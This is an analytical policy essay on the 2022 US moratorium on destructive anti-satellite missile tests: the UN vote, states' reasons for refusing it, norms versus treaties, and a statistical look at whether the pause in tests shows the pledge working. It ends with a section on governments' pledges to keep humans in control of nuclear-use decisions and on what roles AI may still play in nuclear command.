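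American diplomacy was the other large factor. Before the vote, the United States held informal sessions to explain what debris does, and the South African interviewee credited these with convincing the South African government. The United States also accepted changes freely. One interviewee said the Americans "just took everybody's suggestion", which made it hard for anyone to refuse.

The Non-Aligned Movement was the hardest group to persuade. An interviewee from one of its member states told Sooi that many delegations at first planned not to vote yes, because they saw the resolution as a way to embarrass China, India and Russia over their past tests. Some thought that supporting it would oblige them to support the Russian and Chinese draft treaty too, for balance. Then one member of the movement spoke in favor, and the others no longer had a common position against it. Delegates with little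 technical guidance from home often follow the movement's usual line, so dissent by one member could free many others to vote yes, which a US ally's support could not have done.

### Why others refused

On 26 October 2022, before the committee voted, Belarus, China, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela issued a joint statement calling the American commitment a step in the right direction but "insufficient" to prevent an arms race in space. The governments that later voted no gave similar reasons, and Sooi found that supporters had often cited the same facts. Both sides agreed, for example, that the resolution was narrow. Supporters called this a good place to start, while opponents pointed out that states would remain free to build anti-satellite weapons, deploy them and use them in a war.

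Opponents also made what Sooi calls the "sword and shield" argument. A state that has proved it can destroy satellites can use that ability both to attack and to deter attacks on its own satellites. Ending tests now would let the United States keep these advantages while preventing newcomers from gaining them. Iran and Russia told the committee that the burden would fall mainly on developing states.

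This complaint makes more sense coming from Iran than from Russia or China, which have already proved their weapons. The pledge also permits a good deal of testing. Since 2007, China has test-fired its missiles without destroying a satellite, and Russia did the same for years before it hit Cosmos 1408. A newcomer could test this way too and would give up only the final step of destroying a satellite.

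Sooi's Chinese expert argued that a state with a proven weapon has no technical reason to test it again, and that international pressure and legal liability already discourage it from doing so. But a state under severe threat, the expert said, might destroy one of its own satellites to show its determination. On this view, the American initiative was an attempt to remove that option from rivals. The expert added that a state opposing the resolution wanted to keep the possibility of a test for its deterrent value, and was not necessarily planning one.

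If this is right, the benefit of testing depends on the political situation. In a quiet year, a test would bring a state like China almost nothing except blame, and an American announcement could be enough to persuade it not to test. In a crisis over Taiwan, the same test might be very useful, and the expert doubted that a treaty would stop a state that believed its survival was at stake. Chinese officials could therefore refuse the pledge without intending to test in normal times.

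The Chinese expert also pointed out that the United States could repeat its 2008 shot and again deny that it was a test. Russia's expert raised the related problem of telling an anti-satellite test from a missile-defense test, and mentioned a suspicion that the whole initiative was a "cunning plan" to take away a Russian capability while the United States kept its own. The war in Ukraine had added a motive. Ukrainian forces were relying on commercial satellites, Russian officials had warned that these might become targets, and it would have looked odd for Russia to endorse a ban on testing a weapon against them. (The expert doubted that Russia really wanted to use one in that war.)

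Both experts also gave a simpler reason, that the proposal was American. The Chinese expert said that in the current climate China and the United States find it very hard to support each other's initiatives. The Russian expert thought that before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine there had been signs of a compromise, in which states would start with norms and move on to a treaty. Distrust of the sponsor is hard to separate from the substantive objections, because a government that feels it is likely to read gaps in the text as deliberate.

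Most abstainers took positions between the two camps. India said it preferred a binding, verifiable agreement covering all threats in space, and that debris was a matter for the UN committee on peaceful uses of space in Vienna. Pakistan praised several parts of the text but objected that it covered only one kind of weapon and only its testing. Sri Lanka had welcomed the national pledges as a positive first step, but it abstained on the resolution and made no pledge. The anonymous interviewee from the Non-Aligned Movement said the states abstained because they were afraid of offending Russia, China or India.

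### Why votes did not become pledges

Governments find it easier to vote for a UN resolution than to make a pledge themselves. The South African interviewee explained that the resolution was short and that diplomats could settle it at a political level, whereas a pledge would need a high-level decision by every ministry concerned, backed by technical and legal advice. Developing countries often have few specialists who can give that advice. Diplomats also have to persuade their governments that tests threaten their country's interests, and may not have the evidence to do so.

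Some governments also saw no reason for the pledge to come from them. The Philippine interviewee said that the Philippines was considering it but had no anti-satellite missiles, and that it was for the states that have them to declare a moratorium. Others disliked the symbolism. The South African representative said that developed states, having reached certain milestones, seemed to be telling developing ones not to reach them. A member of the Non-Aligned Movement also risks looking like an American ally if it joins a list made up almost entirely of them.

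Hyerin Kim, a South Korean official, suggested at the same 2023 conference as Schaffer that governments needed time to review the effects at home. That was reasonable six months after the vote, but more than three years after it, lack of time cannot explain why almost nobody has joined, unless ministries never started the review. Brazil has repeatedly urged other states to pledge but had not done so itself when Sooi wrote.

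Schaffer answered the Philippine objection by saying that pledges from states without missiles still count, because a norm is made of public commitments. These pledges do have some value, because each one commits a government to condemning the next test, and a government that might buy or build interceptors in twenty years has already ruled out one use of them. But Chinese planners learn nothing new about what their rivals will do from another pledge by a state like Austria. They would learn something from an Indian pledge, because India has the missile and has used it. Sooi and his Russian expert both thought India might vote for the resolution if it came up again. The expert thought so because India wanted to join American space projects. A yes vote would still not be a pledge, and India has made none so far.

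The Federation of American Scientists recommends that future proposals acknowledge every state that has tested anti-satellite weapons, instead of naming only China and Russia as the 2022 announcement did, because singling out some of them deepens divisions. This change might win over hesitant states. It would not have won Russia's vote in 2022, but it would have removed a fair complaint for undecided governments, and the United States would have given up almost nothing.

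### Companies add their names

The campaign also reached satellite operators, who bear much of the cost of debris. In November 2023 the Secure World Foundation published a statement in which 26 companies supported the national pledges and encouraged more countries to make them (*26 aerospace companies sign statement against destructive anti-satellite tests*, 2023). By 19 March 2025 the statement had 54 signatories from 17 countries, including Iridium, Eutelsat and Amazon's satellite internet project. The signatories argue that debris raises the cost of operating in low orbit and makes investors uncertain (Secure World Foundation, *Space Industry Statement in Support of International Commitments*, 2023).

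The signatures show that the countries concerned have a domestic interest group, and the earlier moratoria suggest that such groups can matter. One signatory is from India and another from South Africa, whose governments have not pledged. No Chinese or Russian company signed, so the list puts no pressure on China or Russia, where it would matter most. SpaceX, which operates the most satellites, is also missing.

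One signatory, Mark Mozena of Planet, an American company with hundreds of imaging satellites, went much further in 2023 and called for a binding international ban on all debris-creating weapons and activities. He argued that this would answer the criticism that the United States gives up nothing in a moratorium because it has already tested. Russia and China make essentially the same criticism, and his proposal sounds close to theirs.

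### Voluntary norms or a binding treaty

States have argued since the 1980s over whether to begin with rules of behavior or with a treaty. Several UN bodies have worked at the same time on the prevention of an arms race in outer space (PAROS), and *The History of PAROS* (2025), from VCDNP, a disarmament research center in Vienna, describes these efforts as sometimes contradictory and increasingly competitive.

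There are serious arguments for a treaty, whatever one thinks of its sponsors. A treaty creates duties that other parties can invoke. It also applies the same terms to everyone, whereas the states that propose a voluntary norm choose which behavior to call irresponsible. China complained that its critics were judging hard law by soft law, meaning that they condemned acts no law forbids. A state that agrees to small, separate norms may also lose leverage. If the United States gets the restriction it wants most, it has less reason to negotiate about the weapons that worry China and Russia, above all interceptors based in orbit.

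Pakistan restated the case in October 2026. Its delegate, Husham Ahmed, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that voluntary measures could neither replace binding obligations "nor be made a precondition for them", according to Arab News. He argued that governments should act before deployments in space became established and harder to reverse. The month before, the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, had acknowledged for the first time that the United States had weapons in orbit. The 2022 pledge does not cover such weapons, as opponents of the resolution had said at the time. Pakistan is not neutral, since it relies on China for satellite launches and astronaut training, but that does not make its argument wrong.

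American allies have also been quiet about American plans. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the only ally to take a public position in 2025 on the Golden Dome shield and its orbital interceptors was Canada, whose defense minister said his country should join. Some experts thought this contradicted Canada's commitment to responsible behavior in space. If the states that promote norms apply them mainly to rivals, they confirm China's claim that norms are a political tool.

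Supporters of norms reply that the choice is between a modest measure now and none for a long time. Brazil would prefer a treaty, but decided to support a gradual approach because the major powers no longer trust one another enough to negotiate one. Canada's representative said that treaties usually grow out of norms that states already share, and that Canada could probably support a binding ban on these tests in principle. One Western government sees little practical difference between a norm and a treaty, since it would carry out a political commitment as seriously as a legal one.

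A legally binding treaty would offer less protection than its advocates suggest. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 bound Washington and Moscow to limit their missile defenses, but the United States withdrew in 2002. It had to give six months' notice, more warning than a president would have to give before dropping the 2022 pledge, but nobody could stop it. China's expert similarly doubted that any treaty would hold in a struggle for survival, which went against his or her own government's position.

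China's conduct also weakens its case. In early December 2026, its foreign ministry again called for a binding instrument on arms control in space. According to CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*, the Pentagon had just confirmed that China tested a kinetic weapon in low orbit in late October, and the ministry's spokeswoman declined to discuss the test. President Trump said in response that the United States was also testing "a lot of things in space".

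The two sides disagree less about legal form than their statements suggest. Russia promotes its own voluntary pledge not to be the first to place weapons in orbit, and its expert cited that pledge as proof that norms and treaties can work together. India has said it remains open to non-binding measures. On the other side, Israel voted for resolution 77/41 but dissociated itself from the paragraph that mentions binding agreements. *A Results-Oriented and Form-Flexible Approach to PAROS* (Reitmann, 2025) proposes leaving the legal form open and concentrating on results.

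The underlying disagreement is about which weapons to limit. The United States wants to limit missiles fired from the ground at satellites, while Russia and China want to limit weapons in orbit and missile defense. Each side has found a legal reason to start with the other's weapons. At UN talks in July 2026, some states proposed making the test ban binding, which should have met the demand for a legal commitment, but others replied that a ban on testing was still too narrow.

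### Can there be a line without the states that might cross it?

A line can influence states that never accept it. France and China never joined the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and went on testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France stopped in 1974, under pressure from its Pacific neighbors and the court case they brought, and China stopped in 1980. By then more than a hundred states had joined the treaty, and each atmospheric test had made the two holdouts more conspicuous.

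In that case, though, the two largest nuclear powers had already joined. No nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. By late 2022 it had 91 signatories, and all nine states believed to have nuclear weapons voted against the annual resolution supporting it. Its members have made their views known, but no nuclear power plans its forces around the treaty. The 2022 pledge falls between these cases, since one of the four states known to have tested anti-satellite weapons has made it. It is probably closer to the second case, because that state is a rival of two of the others.

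Whether the pledges can create binding law also depends on which states join. In a 1969 case about the North Sea continental shelf, the International Court of Justice said that a new customary rule needs the consistent practice of many states, including those whose interests are specially affected. China, India and Russia are plainly among these. Because they have refused to make the pledge, it is hard to argue that the pledges have created a law against destructive tests, even one that binds only states that never objected.

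Schelling's idea of a focal point sets a lower standard, because parties only have to expect one another to stop at the same place. Russian and Chinese diplomats called the pledge a step in the right direction and complained precisely about what it leaves out, so their governments must know exactly where the line is. But the pledge has not given anyone a reason to expect that Moscow, Beijing or New Delhi will stop there because the line exists. If American officials expect China not to destroy another satellite, they can base that on its record since 2007, the debris that would threaten its own space station, or the drawbacks its expert listed, all of which would apply even if Harris had never announced the pledge.

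The pledge and the vote would matter more after a violation. Russia's test in 2021 drew criticism mainly from Western governments, and Russia could dismiss that criticism as an argument about how much debris is dangerous. If Russia destroyed another satellite now, 155 states would already have voted for a text that calls on every country to renounce that act, and Russia would have to explain itself to Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa as well as to Washington. It is uncertain whether those governments would speak up, since many of them voted yes on the understanding that they were promising nothing.

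## Telling whether the line is holding

No state has destroyed a satellite with a missile since Russia hit Cosmos 1408 on 15 November 2021. In June 2026 the Secure World Foundation (2026) published new summaries of American, Russian, Chinese and Indian testing. *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet* (Samson 2026) describes years of flight tests of the Nudol missile but only one satellite intercept, in 2021. A destructive test after June would have been hard to hide because of its debris. China reportedly tested a weapon in orbit in October 2026, but it was not a missile fired from the ground.

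By late November 2026 the American pledge was 4.6 years old, and no country had conducted a destructive test of a direct-ascent anti-satellite missile since it was made. This is weaker evidence of success than it seems, because such tests were also rare before the pledge.

### How long a quiet spell has to last

States destroyed four satellites with missiles in the 15.3 years between January 2007 and the Vandenberg speech in April 2022, a rate of 0.26 a year. Suppose the pledge changed nothing and tests continue at random at this average rate. The number of tests in any period then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events, and the chance of no tests in *t* years at a rate of *r* a year is e^(−*rt*). With *r* = 0.26 and *t* = 4.6, the chance is 30 percent, so a gap this long would be unremarkable even without the pledge.

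Other reasonable ways of counting make the gap even less surprising.

| Intercepts counted, up to April 2022 | Number | Rate a year | Chance of 4.6 quiet years | Quiet years needed before chance falls below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From January 2007 | 4 | 0.26 | 30% | 11 |
| From January 2007, without the American shot of 2008 | 3 | 0.20 | 41% | 15 |
| After the American test of September 1985 | 4 | 0.11 | 60% | 27 |

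The middle row follows the Carnegie Endowment, which in 2021 called the Russian test the third of its kind since 2007. That count leaves out the American shot of 2008, which makes sense if the shot was a safety operation, as Washington claimed. Even at the highest rate in the table, the pause in such tests would have to last until the autumn of 2033 before chance became an unlikely explanation by the usual 5 percent standard.

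The formula assumes that tests do not influence one another, but they probably do. Many observers saw the American shot of 2008 as a response to the Chinese test a year earlier. If tests come in clusters, the gaps between clusters are longer than the formula predicts, and a quiet spell is weaker evidence that the line is holding. Eleven years passed between the American shot and the Indian test of 2019, before any state had made the pledge.

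The formula also assumes a constant rate, but tests may have been becoming more frequent before the pledge. India and Russia both destroyed satellites in the three years before it, a rate of 0.65 a year. If that rate had continued, the chance of 4.6 years without a test would have been only 5 percent. But this count starts on the day of the Indian test, so it was certain to include at least one test. Excluding the Indian test raises the chance to 22 percent. The first row of the table has the same flaw because it starts with the Chinese test, and the same correction raises its figure from 30 to 41 percent. The end date also biases every count upward, since the United States made the pledge in response to a test five months earlier.

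These percentages give the chance of a quiet spell if the pledge had no effect, not the chance that the pledge worked. If the pledge had stopped all tests, a quiet spell would have been certain, or about 3.3 times as likely as if it had no effect. Someone who started with a 10 percent belief that the pledge would stop all tests should now raise it to a little over 25 percent, or to about 15 percent using the long-run rate in the last row. If the pledge only halved the rate, a quiet spell would have been 55 percent likely, less than twice as likely as with no effect.

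The absence of tests is also weak evidence that the pledge has restrained the United States, the only one of the four states to have made it. The United States fired at a satellite once between 2007 and 2022. At that rate, the chance of no American shot in 4.6 years would be 74 percent even without a pledge.

### Competition outside the line

No state was destroying satellites with missiles, but the rivalry in space continued by means the pledge does not cover. The largest project is Golden Dome, the missile shield with orbital interceptors that President Trump ordered on 27 January 2025. American missile defense had previously aimed to stop attacks by states such as Iran and North Korea, but the new shield is meant to stop any missile, including China's and Russia's (Raju 2026, *Space security governance*).

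In a CSIS panel discussion, *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation said that by May 2026 the government had awarded 12 contracts for the orbital interceptors and was aiming to have the first ones working by 2028. The interceptors are supposed to hit missiles shortly after launch, but she pointed out that they could also be aimed up at satellites. The United States may not build them in large numbers. Trump put the cost of the shield at $175 billion, but Samson cited a later Congressional Budget Office estimate of more than $1 trillion, and the Space Force says it will drop the orbital layer if the price is too high.

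On 14 September 2026 the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said that the United States already had "on-orbit" weapons that could defend its forces. He did not say what they were, when they were deployed or whether they had been tested, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says China Tested Space Weapon in Low-Earth Orbit*. Samson suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* that they might be jammers, because the United States has long avoided creating debris for its own sake.

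China's test in late October took place about 200 miles (320 km) up. Four people told Reuters that the weapon strikes a satellite with a missile or other projectile. Two of them said the test left no debris field that could endanger other spacecraft, CBS News reported. China's embassy in Washington said it was unaware of any such test. Nobody has said publicly whether the weapon hit anything. India's 2019 intercept, at a similar altitude, left more than 100 catalogued pieces, so other states would probably have seen a high-speed collision. The Chinese weapon may have missed on purpose or had no target. If so, the test was the orbital equivalent of the missile fly-bys that the American pledge allows.

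Russia has moved military satellites close to other countries' satellites. In May 2026 it used a lot of fuel to reposition four of them, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*. Clayton Swope, a space analyst at CSIS, said on the panel that they had moved into the same orbital plane as a satellite owned by ICEYE, a company that sells images to Ukraine. A satellite needs little fuel to stay near another in the same plane. Swope considered the move threatening, though he couldn't tell whether Russia planned to jam the ICEYE satellite, inspect it or only send a message.

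Russia has also made its satellites harder to identify. A UN convention adopted in 1974 requires states to register the objects they launch. A Russian law in force since July 2025 keeps information about the country's military satellites secret, and Russia left Kosmos-2600 out of its reporting in February 2026. According to *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites* (Gohd, 2026), the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell reported on 1 December that Russia had told the UN it would no longer provide information on any of its military satellites. Trackers can still see the satellites and infer that they are military, but Russia's filings will no longer help anyone work out what they are for.

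This matters little for a ban on destructive missile tests, which anyone can detect from the debris. It would matter more for a future limit on weapons in orbit, because other states would need to know what each satellite does. The question is urgent because German media reported in late 2026 that NATO intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite that year. NATO has not confirmed the reports, and in 2024 Russia denied developing such a weapon.

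These developments show the limits of the pledge, but not that it moved the rivalry into orbit. The Space Force lists probable Russian prototypes of orbital anti-satellite weapons in 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025. Two of the five came well before the American pledge, and the pace has barely changed since. *Russian Co-orbital Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet* (Samson, 2026) traces Russian work on such weapons back to Soviet programs. American plans for missile defense in orbit go back at least to President Reagan's 1983 proposal. Both countries would probably have pursued these weapons in the 2020s even if no one had renounced missile tests.

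### Two explanations for the quiet

Governments may have avoided tests that create debris because of the pledge and the UN vote. Or they may have had other reasons not to destroy satellites, and the pledge may have made no difference. Both explanations fit most of the record.

| What happened | If the line steered testing | If the line was irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| No state has destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2021 | Governments expected wider blame after the UN vote | Tests were rare before 2022 too |
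| China's orbital test left no dangerous debris | China avoided the kind of harm that 155 states had voted against | China had already avoided such harm since 2007 |
| The United States has not tested | Its promise held | Its military saw no use for a test |
| Russia has gone on developing orbital weapons | Competition moved to weapons the line does not cover | Russia was already developing them |

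The second explanation is stronger for the United States, whose military already knew that its weapon worked and had been told to limit long-lived debris. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin gave that instruction in July 2021, nine months before the pledge, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.

The prospect of debris is also the better explanation for China. When the moderator of the CSIS panel asked whether anything had deterred attacks on satellites, Samson said the prospect of debris had. A country that wants to use space later, such as China, would hurt its own chances by destroying satellites. She did not mention the pledge in this answer, although her foundation has campaigned for it since 2022. This is one expert's opinion, but she had good reason to credit the pledge if she thought it had made the difference.

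The irrelevance explanation is weaker for states that have less to lose from debris. Swope said that Russia has less invested in space today and might be willing to "wreck space for everyone". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) describes serious Russian thinking about making low orbit unusable in a nuclear war. Fear of debris cannot be restraining a state that is considering this. But the pledge probably isn't restraining Russia either, since it voted against the resolution and never made the pledge. Russia may simply have had no further need for a test after 2021.

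A clearer answer would require a case in which a government wanted to destroy a satellite and decided not to. If its officials later said they had feared condemnation under the 2022 resolution, the line would deserve some credit. No such case has become public. A country that has never hit a satellite would be a better test than the United States, because it would learn more from a destructive test and might lose less from the debris.

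### What the Trump administration has done with the pledge

The Trump administration appears to have neither confirmed nor withdrawn the pledge, despite the Secure World Foundation's appeal in early 2025 to keep it. Trump's main order on space policy, signed on 18 December 2025, prioritizes American superiority, threat detection and missile defense. According to Raju, it mentions allies only for what they can contribute to the United States and to collective security. The order marks a change from earlier administrations, which used space as a tool of diplomacy.

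Because the pledge has no end date, it remains in force until a government ends it. American analysts still treat it as in force. At the CSIS panel in May 2026, Swope wondered how the government would reconcile a test of an orbital interceptor with the moratorium. He would have had no reason to raise this if he thought the moratorium had lapsed.

The government may have no plans for a destructive missile test and no interest in discussing one, but its continued silence makes the pledge less useful to others. Other governments cannot tell whether the United States still considers itself committed or just has not thought about it. A diplomat trying to persuade India or Brazil to make the pledge would also find it awkward that the country that started it no longer defends it in public.

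In 2025 the United States voted against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. The resolution passed by 177 votes to 2, with only Israel joining the United States in opposition and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States also voted against a resolution on transparency and confidence-building measures in space, which passed by 173 votes to 3. A year earlier, under President Biden, the First Committee had approved both texts without a vote, according to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*.

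American delegates said they opposed the arms-race resolution because it referred to the Russian and Chinese draft treaty, which they called "a failure". They gave a similar reason for voting against it in 2018, during Trump's first term. The vote was therefore not a rejection of the 2022 pledge. None of the four space resolutions described in the UN summary for 2025 was about anti-satellite missile tests, so the United States did not have to take a public position on its pledge.

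The American votes for 2026 are not yet clear. Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper, reported in August that Russia would introduce new resolutions against an arms race in space at that autumn's session. American votes on those resolutions would reflect the country's view of Russia's proposals more than its view of the missile-test pledge. A resolution reaffirming the 2022 text would be a better test of American support for the pledge, and any of the other 37 adopters could introduce one.

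### The working group that reports in 2028

The best place to revive the pledge is probably a UN working group on preventing an arms race in outer space. The First Committee approved the group in late 2024 by 168 votes to 2, with Russia and Nicaragua against. It replaced two groups that would have met in parallel, one on norms of responsible behavior and the other on a binding treaty. It is scheduled to meet in Geneva for two five-day sessions a year from 2025 to 2028, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). It is to recommend measures to the General Assembly, and it can adopt conclusions only if every member state accepts them.

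At the group's first session, in April 2025, states could not agree on an agenda or on whether to admit outside organizations, and part of the session was closed. Raju cites observers who blamed Russia's procedural objections. In July 2025 states agreed on an agenda and on a way to admit organizations that no state objects to, and began discussing substance. The Secure World Foundation called the progress cautious and noted that delegates had kept silent on key threats.

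The third session took place in Geneva from 6 to 10 July 2026. Its agenda covered destructive activities, self-restraint, close approaches between satellites and the protection of civilian services, according to VCDNP's *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026). The Philippine space agency, PhilSA (2026), reported that the Philippines discussed technical and operational measures states could use to restrain themselves. The session was friendlier than earlier ones, but states still disagreed about whether a ban on tests was too narrow.

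Samson was cautiously optimistic about the group in May 2026. She argued that China has invested so much in space that it wants the talks to continue, and that talks can help governments agree on responsible behavior even if they produce no final document. The moderator, Kari Bingen, was openly pessimistic, recalling that Russia and China had not even agreed to the meeting notes in an earlier round.

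The consensus rule makes a strong endorsement of the test ban unlikely. Russia, China and India would all have to accept it, and they would probably ask for limits on weapons in orbit in return. The United States would have to accept those limits in 2028, the year it hopes to have its first orbital interceptors working. The group might instead agree on a general sentence about avoiding debris, which would be less useful because it would reopen the question of how much debris is too much.

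Even if nobody destroys a satellite with a missile by the end of 2028, 6.7 years after the pledge, that will not settle whether the pledge is working. At the rate of such tests since 2007, a gap that long would have a 17 percent chance of happening without any pledge.

### Signs that the line is failing

The absence of tests will remain weak evidence for years that the line is holding, so what governments say and build is a better guide. Three developments would be especially worrying, and all could happen before anyone destroys another satellite.

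**Redefinition.** A government can claim to have kept a promise by reading its words more narrowly than others did. But some acts that the wording leaves open are also consistent with the promise's purpose. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2022 that the pledge still allowed tests against simulated targets in orbit. Such tests fit the pledge's purpose as well as its wording because they create no orbital debris.

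Golden Dome is a harder case. Swope raised the possibility that testing an orbital interceptor outside the atmosphere would create debris, and he thought the United States would say this did not violate the moratorium. He called that "wordsmithing," and Samson agreed that it would follow the letter of the pledge but not its spirit. The legal argument would be sound, because such an interceptor is not a direct-ascent weapon. But the other states joined a campaign against debris, and they may not care where the interceptor was launched from. The amount of debris would also matter. If the target were a ballistic missile that never reached orbit, most of the fragments would fall back quickly, and the comparison with Russia's test would be weak. If the target were a satellite, the United States would be conducting from orbit the kind of destructive test it had promised not to conduct from the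 ground.

An official who wanted to loosen the pledge might also start saying that the United States had promised to avoid "long-lived debris" rather than destructive tests. That wording would allow a low intercept like the American one in 2008 or India's in 2019.

**Silence after a breach.** The line can survive a breach if other states treat it as a breach. After a destructive test, the protests that would matter most are those from governments outside the Western alliances and, if the United States were responsible, from American allies. The responses to recent events are not encouraging, though none of the events broke the pledge. After the Chinese test in October 2026, a Pentagon official said it showed that space was a "warfighting domain", and Trump replied that the United States was testing things too. Neither welcomed the absence of dangerous debris, although Washington had spent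 2022 telling other governments that debris was the problem.

A moratorium can also fail without a breach that everyone can see, as the dispute over secret nuclear tests shows. New Paradigms Forum's *On Nuclear Testing and Outer Space Security*, by a former official of the first Trump administration, repeats the American accusations of secret testing against Russia and China, which both countries deny. A moratorium on destructive missile tests could not easily fail this way, because the tests are so conspicuous. A ban that included weapons in orbit would be more vulnerable, as the uncertainty about what China's weapon did in October shows.

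**Some countries that made the pledge are still developing ways to attack satellites.** The Secure World Foundation's 2026 report covers 13 countries that are doing so, seven of which have made the pledge: the United States, Australia, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. In 2025 the British government proposed investing in anti-satellite weapons based on Earth and in orbit. It had previously been the only permanent member of the Security Council not actively pursuing them, according to Raju. France said it might need to "neutralise" an adversary's capabilities, and Germany set aside €35 billion for military space by 2030.

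These plans do not yet show that the pledge is failing. The Secure World Foundation reports that France and Germany have shown interest in lasers that would interfere with a satellite without destroying it. A state that builds such a laser instead of a missile is doing what supporters of the pledge would prefer. The British plan is less clear, since a weapon based on Earth could be a jammer or a missile.

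A more serious sign would be an adopter's decision to build a missile designed to hit satellites. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2022 that the United States had not declared an intention to field one since the Cold War. It does have interceptors that can hit satellites, and the Federation of American Scientists expects Golden Dome to include improvements to the SM-3, the type that hit USA-193. Better missile defenses would not in themselves break with the 2022 policy. But if the United States announced a dedicated anti-satellite missile, other governments could reasonably conclude that it had given up testing the weapon while still planning to use it. China and Russia, which are already developing such missiles, would then have little reason to see the American pledge as restraint.

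## Pledges already made about AI

In 2022, the year of the missile-test pledge, the United States, Britain and France also made a promise about artificial intelligence, saying that humans would stay in control of their nuclear weapons. Breaking this promise would leave no trace, whereas an anti-satellite missile test leaves visible debris in orbit. China, Russia, India and Pakistan have since made similar statements. AI companies have also made promises about how they will develop their systems, and one of the best known lasted less than two and a half years.

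### How the human-control pledge spread

In 2021 an American commission on AI and national security urged the main nuclear states to declare that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, lists later government statements. Britain made the earliest statement listed, in a June 2022 strategy for AI in defense, and encouraged the other nuclear states to do the same.

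The United States, Britain and France then made a joint commitment in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for that year's review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised to maintain human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ..." about using nuclear weapons. In October 2022 the United States repeated the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, its main statement of nuclear policy, this time pledging to keep a human "in the loop". The Pentagon uses that phrase for weapons that can engage a target only after a human operator has selected and authorized it. A human "on the loop" can only stop a machine that is already acting.

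| Who and when | What stays with humans |
|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | Political control of its nuclear weapons |
| France, Britain and the United States, July 2022 | Control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| United States, October 2022 | A place "in the loop" for the same kinds of action, whether the president is starting or ending nuclear use |
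| China and the United States, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan, in a submission to the UN | "Meaningful" control over decisions on nuclear use |
| India, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Russia, spring 2026 | "Decisive" involvement and judgment in the nuclear field |

In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly invited China and Russia to make the same commitment, according to TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. China did so on 16 November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never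 made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China's official summary of the meeting made the same point, Dawn reported.

China has never joined the missile-test pledge, but it did agree to the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The form of the statement may help explain why. The two presidents made it together, so Xi did not have to add his country's name to an American list. The statement also took nothing away from China, since no Chinese leader is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war. A promise not to destroy satellites, however, removes an option that Chinese officials might want in a crisis over Taiwan.

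The two presidents also agreed to a narrower text than the one the United States had agreed with its allies. It covered only the decision itself, not the actions that inform it and carry it out, and in it they "affirmed the need" for human control without promising to maintain it. A year later China went somewhat further in a white paper on arms control, calling it essential that humans take "ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons be under human control.

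Russia took the longest to make a statement of this kind. In December 2024 it told the UN that human control over weapons using AI was "an important constraint", but it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. In its report to the 2026 NPT review conference, Russia stated that its president takes the decision to use nuclear weapons and that human involvement is decisive, an approach it called "an absolute constant" amid technological progress. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a Strategic Simplicity newsletter analysis written before the conference, reported no known earlier Russian statement like it and called it encouraging. However, the statement describes a practice without promising to continue it, so counting Russia among the states that have made the pledge is generous.

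The commitment also survived a change of government in Washington. Congress included a version of it in the defense act for fiscal year 2025, declaring it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised in its own NPT report to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", but it has been silent about the missile-test pledge. One likely reason for the difference is that NPT members called on the nuclear powers in 2010 to report on what they were doing, so an administration has to decide every few years whether to repeat its predecessor's words. No one asks the United States for periodic reports on missile tests against satellites.

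### What AI may still do

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) lists the functions of nuclear command and control, which include detecting and characterizing an attack, planning, bringing decision-makers together in a conference, and receiving and executing the president's orders. The review also includes plans for "advanced decision support technology" in the next generation of these systems, so the U.S. government promised to keep humans in the loop while also planning to give them more help from machines. The table applies a plain reading of the Lima wording and the Western wording to each function.

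| Step | What AI might do | Lima wording, 2024 | Western wording, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Pick out a launch in sensor data | Allowed | Allowed if humans stay involved in critical actions |
| Planning | Propose targets | Allowed | Allowed if humans stay involved in critical actions |
| Advice | Rank the possible responses | Allowed | Allowed if humans stay involved in critical actions |
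| Decision | Choose to use nuclear weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Execution | Carry out the order | Not mentioned | Humans must stay involved |

The decision is the only row where both wordings set a bright line. The Western wording covers more but is less clear, because each government judges which actions are "critical". An officer who glances at a screen before passing on a warning is also involved in some sense. The Lima wording avoids this problem because it does not cover warnings.

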